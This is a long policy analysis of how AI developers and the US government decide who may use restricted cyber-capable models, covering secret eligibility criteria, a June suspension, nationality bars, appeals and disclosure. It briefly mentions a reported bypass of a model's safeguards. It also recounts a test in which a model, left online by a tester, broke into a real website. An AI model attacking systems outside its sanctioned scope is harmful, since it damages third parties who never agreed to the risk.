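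The developer has a legitimate complaint about the researcher, who gave it only two days' notice and published three prompts that still worked. It can hold this against her if it would treat anyone else the same way. Counting the correction or the bad press against her would be unfair, but reviewers will find both difficult to ignore. One safeguard is to remove her conclusions from the file and leave in her methods and conduct. Employees who worked on the original test should not take part in the decision. If the reviewers would have admitted somebody who behaved the same way and praised the model, they should admit her.

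Anthropic's dealings with METR are some evidence that a developer can tolerate criticism. METR published a negative review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and a month later Anthropic cited new tests by METR in the system card for Mythos 5. But METR is well known, and journalists would ask questions if Anthropic dropped it, whereas they probably wouldn't notice if a developer refused access to a researcher who works alone.

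Even a mild preference for friendly evaluators changes what the public learns. Suppose a developer starts with 100 evaluators, half of whom tend to find serious faults. Each year it renews access for 70% of these critics and 90% of the others. After four renewals, about 12 critics and 33 others remain, so the share of critics has fallen from 50% to 27%. This happens without the developer censoring any reports, and it may have had a plausible excuse for each refusal.

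A longer approval would weaken this effect. The developer could grant access for the whole study plus six months for follow-up, and agree in advance to end it early only for a breach of the rules. To address its complaint about her conduct, it could also make access conditional on 30 business days' notice before she publishes a prompt that still works. She would have to accept a delay she didn't accept in March. If she agrees, the main objection left in her file concerns the miscounted refusals, and she was right about those.

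## Government approval lists and unpublished criteria

A critic refused access by a developer at least knows which company refused her. Since June 2026, the US government has also helped choose who gets access to some American models, and it has not published how it chooses.

An applicant can read a published rule and work out whether it qualifies. A rule might, for example, admit any utility that supplies drinking water to more than 10,000 people and protects its accounts with security keys. Under case-by-case discretion, an official judges each applicant. The official can admit a useful applicant that a published rule would exclude, or refuse one that meets every condition but is obviously a front for somebody else. But applicants don't know how to prepare, and if two similar utilities get different answers, outsiders can't tell whether one has better security or better political connections.

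Some access criteria are only partly public. OpenAI names the factors it considers for Daybreak Blue but doesn't say how much of each is enough. The government has published less than OpenAI has.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the tests concern only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered.

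Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to select those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure and promote "secure innovation".

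The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. For a small firm, this second wait could matter more than the first, because its competitors may already be using the model.

The order doesn't specify who can be a trusted partner or how to apply. Another section directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That section doesn't mention independent researchers or small security firms.

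The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licensing scheme. The order expressly preserves the powers that other laws give them, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

Also, only developers can choose whether to take part in the framework. A firm that hopes to become a partner has no say in whether OpenAI does. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a firm that was refused would have to rely on another law.

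### Two weeks in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department relied on its export control powers. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), by the American legal non-profit Protect Democracy, calls this a novel use of those powers and reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans.

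The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. No tester had yet found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards, though Anthropic had not claimed they were perfect.

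Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* traces the finding to Amazon, an Anthropic investor. People familiar with the finding told Axios that it concerned work security teams often do to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved requests for defensive help, not mass exploitation.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse its decision. Experts told Axios they feared that developers would try to avoid the same treatment by removing capabilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and government-backed hackers kept theirs.

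The government gave national security as its reason and said little more in public. Axios reports that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped cause the alarm. There is a fair case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, any delay would have helped attackers, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share with the company.

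This argument supports suspending a model before publishing the reasons. It doesn't explain why the letter omitted the technical details, leaving Anthropic to infer which report had prompted the order. It also doesn't explain why the order singled out foreign nationals, since an American criminal could use a bypass just as well. EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision haphazard because the government had not acted against other models with similar cyber capabilities. EFF's standard, that policy should be no more burdensome than necessary, is the necessity test for proportionality.

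Anthropic brought in someone well known for finding flaws, who had sat on several government-led advisory boards, to help assess Amazon's concerns. Axios reports that the administration then cast this person as a "radical Democrat". Opinions like that are less likely to affect the result when officials must apply published criteria.

On 26 June, Mythos 5 returned for a small group of users, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, and OpenAI agreed to approve customers one at a time. This case-by-case discretion came less than a month after the executive order had disclaimed licensing. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) had already called the export controls a de facto licensing system.

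### A framework few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and discussed it with industry on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting. Only companies that take part in the framework will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

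Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. During the government's review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Various officials would share the review, so outsiders would have no single office to contact with questions.

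The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. The exclusion makes some sense, because officials can't select trusted partners for a file anyone can copy. But they could test an open model before its release as easily as a closed one, and the test would matter more because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The best defence of the exclusion is that a voluntary American scheme wouldn't bind the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models, so it would mostly burden their American competitors.

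It is unclear whether the exclusion helps smaller laboratories. Nolan reports that it could reduce regulatory trouble for companies that are trying to catch up, but some argue that it could also drive customers towards closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. They had little chance of finding out in advance, because officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

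Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models and let them shape the rules in their favour. The Information also reported confusion over the list of trusted partners, the companies that get access to the most advanced models before the public.

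Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, along with documents identifying the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, and the government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials withheld every record they found, 60 pages in total, and claimed that they could not separate any part for release.

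One of those records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged government documents such as internal advice. The third seems a weak ground for withholding a finished policy that officials had already gone over with companies, although a court might accept one of the others.

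By 3 December, the government appears to have published no eligibility criteria, list of partners or way to appeal. The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is a single page about their own controls and audits. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will work with public interest groups as well as AI companies, and has until around 1 February 2027 (120 days) to report on risks and opportunities. The deadlines that CNA lists from the 3 December meeting only put the September accord into effect.

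### Does the White House approve individual partners?

The executive order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who may use a model.

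Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would have such a role. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them, and that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* is more cautious, saying only that future releases "could" require government approval. A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

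These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A government can approve which customers get a model early without approving the release itself, and the official, as quoted, denied only approving releases. Under the executive order itself, the government helps select trusted partners. OpenAI's announcement in June is separate evidence that the administration had approved the customers for at least one model.

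The evidence that Gold Eagle would make this arrangement permanent is much weaker because it comes from anonymous sources. By October, individuals could apply to Anthropic for a Mythos model under its published rules. This suggests that White House approval did not become a requirement for every user, though it may still be required for access before release.

Whether any of this is voluntary depends partly on the pressure developers face. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In Nolan's report, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also calls it a de facto licensing regime. They have a point, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's two best models in an evening has good reason to agree when an official suggests removing a customer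 from a list. The customer might never learn that the government suggested it.

### What secrecy protects

Publishing capability thresholds has risks. If the NSA published the tests that determine whether a model is "covered", a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials consider serious and which they can't yet measure. A developer could also train its model to fail those tests to avoid review. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that there are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation secret, and the coalition that wants the framework published largely agrees.

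Publishing rules can also take too long. American agencies usually propose a rule, invite comments for a month or more and then respond to them. If adopting a threshold took six months, the length of the cyber tasks models can handle could grow by a factor of about 2.4 in that time, at the rate AISI estimated in February.

Unpublished criteria favor firms with government contacts. A large company can ask an official what a partner needs and correct its application before submitting it. Suppose a small firm has to hire a lobbyist at $10,000 a month to find out. After six months it has spent $60,000, or 6% of annual revenue if it takes in $1 million a year, and it may have learned only that it needs security keys, which it could have learned for free if the criteria were published.

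Unpublished criteria also hurt the government, because a firm that doesn't know which protections a partner needs is less likely to buy them. Officials also hear fewer objections to a bad criterion if only those it admits have read it. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that legal protections the government said Gold Eagle required could expire on 30 September, so Congress had to consider renewing them while the public still couldn't read the terms of participation.

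### Secret thresholds and public eligibility rules

One compromise is to keep the thresholds for restricting a model secret and publish the rules on who can be a partner. A small firm needs to know that the model is restricted and what it must do to get access, but not which test score led to the restriction.

An eligibility rule could require a partner to maintain software or run a service that at least 100,000 people depend on, use phishing-resistant logins, name a person responsible for the account, and pass an ownership check. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from reading such a rule. Anthropic already publishes more detailed rules for the Mythos line, which includes one of the models the government suspended in June.

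The compromise is harder to apply in some cases:

- A hostile government could set up a company that meets every published condition. Officials could publish the requirement for an ownership check but keep secret which records they search and what makes them suspicious. They could also keep the power to refuse an applicant on specific evidence.
- A new category of partner might reveal a weakness. If officials suddenly opened places for operators of one type of dam controller, attackers might guess that a model had found a flaw in it. Officials could invite those operators privately and publish the category after the repair.
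- A list of partners shows thieves which accounts to steal. The government could instead publish the number of partners by sector and size. If it reported that 190 of 200 partners had more than 1,000 employees, the public would learn a good deal about the scheme without learning any names.
- A small developer needs to know whether its own model is covered. The order lets developers ask, and lets officials share their assessments, so the threshold can stay secret as long as any developer can find out where to ask and gets a prompt answer.

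The compromise fails when officials refuse an applicant because of classified intelligence about her. She may have met every published condition and still not learn why she was refused, so someone with a security clearance would have to review the intelligence on her behalf. But officials are unlikely to hold intelligence on most small firms, and published rules would help those firms even if the thresholds stayed secret permanently.

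An emergency order could follow a similar division. Officials would issue the order and give the developer the technical details in confidence at the same time, then publish the kind of risk involved and their legal authority within 14 days. In June, that deadline would have fallen on the 26th, the day the government let Mythos 5 return to some users. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

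### Nationality as a criterion

Applicants can at least understand nationality as a criterion, but it can still be a poor way to choose users.

The argument for using nationality is that foreign governments can pressure their citizens abroad, for example by threatening their families, and that someone who goes home may be beyond the reach of American courts. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The ordinary rules exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic's account of the June letter mentions no such exemption, even for the company's own staff.

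A bar on all foreign nationals is a crude response to a worry about China. It excludes a Canadian engineer in Toronto but not an American who works in Shanghai for a Chinese company. NIH's rule for genetic data, which bars institutions in listed countries, addresses that worry more directly. Officials could also consider where the user lives, who owns her employer and whether her government has a record of coercing its citizens.

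The bar is also hard to enforce without harming people it doesn't target. A developer that doesn't know its users' nationalities has to remove everyone, as Anthropic did, and a driver's licence of the kind OpenAI accepted for Daybreak Blue doesn't prove citizenship. The order creates work for customers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to evaluate the nationality of people who use AI. A bank can check its personnel files, but a four-person firm with one Canadian tester would lose a quarter of its capacity. Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadians, sued the government within two weeks of the suspension, claiming the restrictions threatened its existence.

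Foreign researchers in the United States are in an especially awkward position. Suppose an Indian postdoctoral researcher at a public university in Michigan tests insulin pumps for security flaws. Under a bar like the one in June, her American colleague could use the model and she could not. The university's lawyers would have to decide whether he could show her what the model found in a pump she had taken apart herself. Officials could fairly object that she may return to India in two years with what she has learned. But they could limit her access to this project, on machines the university manages, and end it when she leaves. These limits would address more of the risk than excluding her because of her nationality, and they should probably apply to her American colleague too.

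Nationality also affects allied governments. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. In September, the UK AI Security Institute lost early access. If nationality was the reason, the rule excluded an institute that produces much of the public evidence on these models' dangers and had worked with its American counterpart to test Kimi K3. The institute published tests of both Astra models in December, so it was not shut out permanently.

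After the June suspension, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against "overreliance on certain models". A foreign hospital or university that takes this advice may well choose an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, and the US government would then have no control over how anyone there uses it.

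## Who should decide applications, and by what procedure

Somebody has to decide who may use a restricted model. In April Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI was nonetheless limiting its more permissive model to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers at the time. Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so a good procedure lets an applicant discover a mistake and have it corrected in time to save her project.

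### Six protections

Every protection needs an exception for emergencies, meaning cases where the developer has specific evidence that waiting would probably lead to serious harm, such as evidence that an account is attacking a hospital's network. A general worry about what a model can do isn't enough, because the developer always has that worry.

If the published criteria are detailed enough for an applicant to predict the result, a reviewer cannot invent a condition after seeing who has applied. In an emergency, a developer could apply a temporary condition before publishing it. For example, if the wording would reveal an unrepaired flaw, the developer could publish the condition after the repair.

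A decision deadline is the date by which the applicant gets an answer. Without one, a developer can refuse people by never replying. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined the schemes through which developers gave researchers free or cheap use of their ordinary models. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications and sent unsuccessful applicants no response, so someone in her fifth week of waiting couldn't tell whether OpenAI had turned her down. If an attack takes up all the reviewers' time, the developer may postpone the deadline, but it should tell applicants the new date.

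When a developer gives reasons for a rejection, the applicant learns which condition she failed and on what evidence. She can then spot simple errors, such as a reviewer crediting her work to somebody with a similar name. The developer may withhold details that would reveal an investigation or a way of detecting fraud, but it should tell her that it is doing so and show the full reasons to whoever hears her appeal.

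An appeal is a fresh decision by someone who took no part in the first one and doesn't work for the person who made it. This guards against reviewers who defend their own mistakes. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend independent reviewers, guaranteed response times, and a faster track for researchers who can show that they belong to a research organisation. The faster track would leave people without an institution waiting longest. In an emergency the developer can suspend the account before hearing an appeal, but it should still hear one.

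A user who gets notice before withdrawal learns when and why her access will end, so her project doesn't collapse overnight and she can point out an error before it does any damage. OpenAI gives notice of planned changes. It told existing Blue users that they had until 1 October to meet its new security requirements, and it has announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber will leave its API on 1 February 2027. Large customers may also have notice written into their contracts. In late August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the final day. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor got about eleven weeks, even though OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. A developer has to close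 a stolen account at once, but it can still explain why to the owner within a day.

Time to finish is a period after approval ends in which the user may complete a defined piece of work. Without it, a researcher might find a flaw and lose access to the model before she can show the maintainers how the flaw works. Security specialists reasonably object that access may linger after it should have ended. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this as a distinct risk and recommends that credentials expire automatically. Time to finish can meet that concern if it is limited to one named project and has its own expiry date. If the work itself is the danger, the developer may allow no extra time.

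### The August loss of access

In August 2026, some OpenAI users lost access without notice or a usable way to correct the mistake. OpenAI had introduced Daybreak Blue on 10 August, and on 19 August people began reporting the loss on the company's community forum. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, they say that the verification page had reset and that they got no email explaining why. One user had passed the check on 11 August, and another had used Blue for a single day.

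OpenAI then posted that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It emailed them a link, but several people reported that they still couldn't verify. Some got an error as soon as they clicked. Others went through the identity check and were rejected, and the page blocked at least one person from trying again after three attempts.

The fullest account is *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says* (2026), by a user who had held trusted access for more than a month. The user writes that support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss of access and advised reapplying. The new application came back as ineligible. Support then replied that it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

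SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access. About a dozen forum posts describe the same problem, though some may come from the same people. OpenAI confirmed the error, but its forum statements and help page give no total. Five is therefore a minimum, based on the researchers' own reports.

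The episode is not good evidence of a crackdown on independent researchers. OpenAI told one of the five users that the fault was its own, and nothing the users reported contradicts this. The episode was confused with news that OpenAI had paused some model training and tightened its internal security. The affected accounts all belonged to individuals, but this is unsurprising because companies join Daybreak through a separate process.

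The nature of the error is less clear. OpenAI says on its help page that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may have wiped out valid approvals. Or it may have let in people who never qualified, in which case OpenAI removed them on purpose and some of the later rejections were right. OpenAI should have restored any valid approvals from its own records, but it had good reason to recheck doubtful ones.

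In both cases OpenAI made the mistake and the users had to fix it. They needed a working form, a reason if they failed, and a member of staff with the power to correct the result. OpenAI apologised, but it reviews their new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee restoring their access. Under a fairer rule, the developer would restore any approval lost through its own error unless it had evidence against that particular user. If it doubted a whole group of approvals, it could give everyone in the group two weeks to verify again before removing anybody.

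### Three possible deciders

The developer makes most of these decisions today, and the US government has made some. Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent intermediary. It would vet researchers and their projects, hand out subsidised access, and authorise each researcher to use the model through a special API or a secure environment. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US National Science Foundation could host it, or the industry could pay for a new organisation.

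The table gives a rough comparison.

| | Developer | Government body | Independent intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Best on the model and how people misuse it | Best on hostile states and criminal groups | Only what the other two share, plus its own experts |
| Conflict of interest | Rivals and critics may apply | Officials may favour allies or punish opponents | Smaller, but it may try to please its funders |
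| Speed | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Probably weeks |
| Cost | Falls on the developer | Falls on taxpayers | Needs new money |
| Liability | Victims can sue a rich company | The law often shields officials | Victims can sue, but it may have little money |
| Confidential research | Can read its critics' plans | May want to exploit unrepaired flaws | Can keep plans from both, but thieves get another target |

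The developer's main advantage is that it sees what users do. If an approved customer starts attacking strangers, the developer can see it in its logs within hours, and its reviewers can learn from the mistake. But a developer that chooses its own researchers can favour work that suits its priorities or doesn't threaten its sales, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out. It may also unintentionally favour people it knows. OpenAI picked 50 outsiders to test GPT-4 before release, and later acknowledged that the group leaned towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. It has since recruited more widely.

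Government bodies can run a fair procedure even when national security is at stake. The US Commerce Department, which cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, also decides ordinary applications for export licences. Its rules require it to resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. If it intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, its specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can later appeal. Officials have kept their criteria for AI partners secret, but they evidently know how to run a more open system. Licensing can still be slow. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of export applications were stuck in the department.

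An intermediary has the weakest conflict of interest, but it may not control what researchers receive. In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new intermediary called Social Science One. Outside scholars chose the projects and Facebook had no say in the selection, but it still controlled the data. The main data didn't arrive until February 2020, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users. The same thing could happen with a hosted model. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the model a developer offers through a research API might differ slightly from the one it sells.

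How much power the intermediary has therefore matters more than who hosts it. In one version that Harrington and Vermeulen describe, a review board makes recommendations that the developer can reject. In another, the developer gives an access key to each of several organisations, which authorise researchers in their own networks and take responsibility for misuse. The strongest version would need a law like the EU's rules on platform data, which leave a company few grounds for refusing a researcher the regulator has approved.

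An intermediary for restricted models would need a wider definition of external researchers than the one in Harrington and Vermeulen's proposal. They include only people who work on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission, so a four-person security company would not count. They did their interviews in spring 2024, when the dispute was about studying models, not about using them to find flaws in other people's software.

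More recent proposals focus more on secure access than on who should grant it. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops between October and December 2025 for a taskforce at the think tank RUSI, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts in all. In May 2026 they found that access decisions "remain ad hoc" and called for shared standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. They assign most technical controls to the developer and many of the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and evaluator jointly. They don't propose that somebody else should decide who gets access.

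OpenAI's commercial partner programme is the closest thing to a working intermediary in 2026. Each partner, such as the consultancy Accenture, decides whom to serve and carries some of the responsibility, much as in the scheme with several keys. But OpenAI chooses the partners, and a partner has no reason to take on a researcher who can't pay.

For most applications, the developer should decide first and an outside body should hear appeals. Developers are faster and know more about misuse, and their conflict of interest matters little when a hospital wants to check its own software. The outside body should also make the first decision when the applicant sells a competing product or wants to study the developer's model, because the conflict then matters a great deal. The government could supply evidence against particular applicants and enforce the published rules without deciding who gets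 access.

### An illustrative design

The following design shows how the protections could work together. It is an illustration, and no developer runs it.

1. The applicant fills in one form with her identity, the work she wants to do and the evidence for it. An automatic check confirms her document and her security key.
2. If she passes, she gets a provisional lower tier the same day. She can review code and analyse malware, with a cap on use, but she can't develop exploits.
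3. The developer decides within ten working days whether to give her the tier she asked for. If it misses the deadline, she keeps the provisional tier and the outside body takes over the case.
4. A refusal names the published condition she failed and the evidence.
5. She has 20 working days to appeal. A reviewer from the outside body decides within 15 working days. Meanwhile she keeps the provisional tier, unless the refusal rests on specific evidence of danger.
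6. Approval lasts a year. The developer sends a reminder 60 days before it ends, asks only what has changed, and lets access continue if its own review is late.

If 2,000 people apply in a year and each application takes three hours to review, the reviews take 6,000 hours. If the developer refuses 200 applicants, half of them appeal, and each appeal takes ten hours, appeals add 1,000 hours. A full-time reviewer has about 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the scheme needs about 4.4 reviewers. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they cost $875,000 a year, or about $440 per application. If 1,500 people renewed each year from the second year and each renewal took an hour, renewals would add 1,500 hours a year.

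This is a small sum for companies that give out tens of millions in credits, and even 10,000 applications a year would need only about 22 people. The harder problem is that applications don't arrive evenly. If 500 people applied on the day a new model came out, the developer would need about 23 reviewers to answer them all within ten working days. It could train staff from other teams to help for two weeks, or announce in advance that the deadline doubles after a launch. The provisional tier makes that delay tolerable because most applicants can start work while they wait.

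The provisional tier is also the riskiest part of the design, because an attacker with a convincing stolen passport would get access too, and would keep it for at least ten days. The tier should therefore contain only what the developer would be willing to give anyone who passes an identity check. For a biology model, that may be only the public version.

### Objections to reasons, appeals and outside deciders

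Giving reasons for a refusal can help bad actors as well as honest applicants. If the developer tells a fraudster that his document looked altered, he will buy a better one, so reasons that concern fraud should stay vague. Most other reasons carry much less risk. An attacker gains very little from learning that he needs a different kind of security key or that exploit development belongs to a higher tier, and he could have learned both from published criteria. Attackers can also learn without being given reasons, by changing one detail and applying again. Limiting the number of attempts hinders them more than withholding reasons does, but attempts that fail because of the developer's own errors shouldn't count.

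In this design, a refused applicant who appeals on the day of the decision could still wait 25 working days in total. That is too long if criminals are already using the flaw she is investigating. The outside body could decide urgent cases in two days and limit its approval to a single project, but it would need enough staff to do so. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, had received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions. An access programme would have far fewer cases, but a panel that heard only a handful of them would do little for the other applicants.

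A more serious problem is that appeals also give attackers a second chance. In the earlier screening example, almost 2% of the people the check refused were malicious, compared with 0.2% of all applicants. If attackers appeal as often as everyone else, about two of every 100 appellants would be malicious. Suppose 40 honest appellants win and each produces $20,000 worth of work they couldn't otherwise have done. After subtracting $125,000 for reviewers' time, the appeals are worth $675,000. If each admitted attacker causes an expected $10 million of harm, that gain disappears once reviewers admit more than about one in 30 malicious appellants, and the original check admitted one in ten malicious applicants.

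So appeal reviewers have to be about three times better at spotting attackers than the first check. Having ten hours instead of three should help, since they can phone a maintainer who has worked with the applicant or ask the applicant to explain her past reports. If they are still unsure, they can approve one project in a secure environment instead of giving her access to the whole tier.

Finally, an outside decider might be careless because others suffer from its mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an error by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers. Irregular meant to run its exercises offline but left a test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the website there. Irregular was testing models, not deciding applications, but the case shows that an outsider's mistake can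 harm a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

The developer doesn't bear most of the harm from a mistake either, because that falls on the victims of an attack. Making an intermediary pay for every misuse would give it the same bias towards refusal as developers, and few charities could afford the insurance. It would be better to hold it responsible for following its procedure. An auditor could check a sample of its approvals and refusals each year, and the funders could replace it if it handled either badly. The developer could still suspend an account in an emergency, so an intermediary's mistake need not last long.

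An outside body would also hold hundreds of research plans. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results, because a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods. Applicants should therefore be able to name the software they want to study without describing the flaw they suspect. The body should also delete their files once the appeal period ends.

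### What a programme should publish

Developers usually report how many people they admit. In May 2026, Machine Herald (2026) relayed TechCrunch's report that OpenAI's cyber programme had grown to "thousands of verified defenders". In April, OpenAI had named some of the organisations that had joined. These disclosures show that the programme is real, but without the number of applicants, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted most of them or very few.

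Overall approval rates and median waiting times can mislead. Suppose 800 people from large companies and 200 individuals apply, and the developer approves 95% of the first group and 30% of the second. It can truthfully announce 820 places and an approval rate of 82%, although it has refused most of the individuals. If the company applicants wait three days and the individuals wait 40, the median wait across all applicants is three days.

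A programme should therefore publish these figures at least twice a year, separately for individuals, small firms, universities and nonprofits, large companies and public bodies:

- applications, approvals, refusals and cases still waiting, for each tier;
- the median wait and the time within which 90% of applicants had an answer;
- refusals under each published reason;
- appeals and how many succeeded;
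- withdrawals, how many came without notice, and how many the developer later reversed as its own error;
- confirmed cases of misuse.

It should also give the figures by region and count people who fail an eligibility check before they can submit a form. Otherwise, people in countries where the programme isn't available will never be counted as refusals. For groups of fewer than ten people, giving a range instead of an exact figure would protect their privacy. Lavinda's proposed measure of how many awards lead to use would show whether approved people could start work.

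A low approval rate for individuals might mean that the rules are unfair, or that more of them sent in weak applications. Few successful appeals might mean that the first decisions were good, or that the appeal reviewers rarely disagree with their colleagues. An outside reviewer could help by reassessing a random sample of refusals, including those that weren't appealed. If 15 out of 50 turned out to be wrong, about 30% of all the programme's refusals would be wrong, give or take 13 percentage points.

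The figures on misuse would be the most valuable, because developers have published almost nothing about whether individuals abuse access more often than employees of large companies. A higher rate among individuals would support stricter checks on them, while an equal or lower rate would make closing the higher tiers to them much harder to defend.
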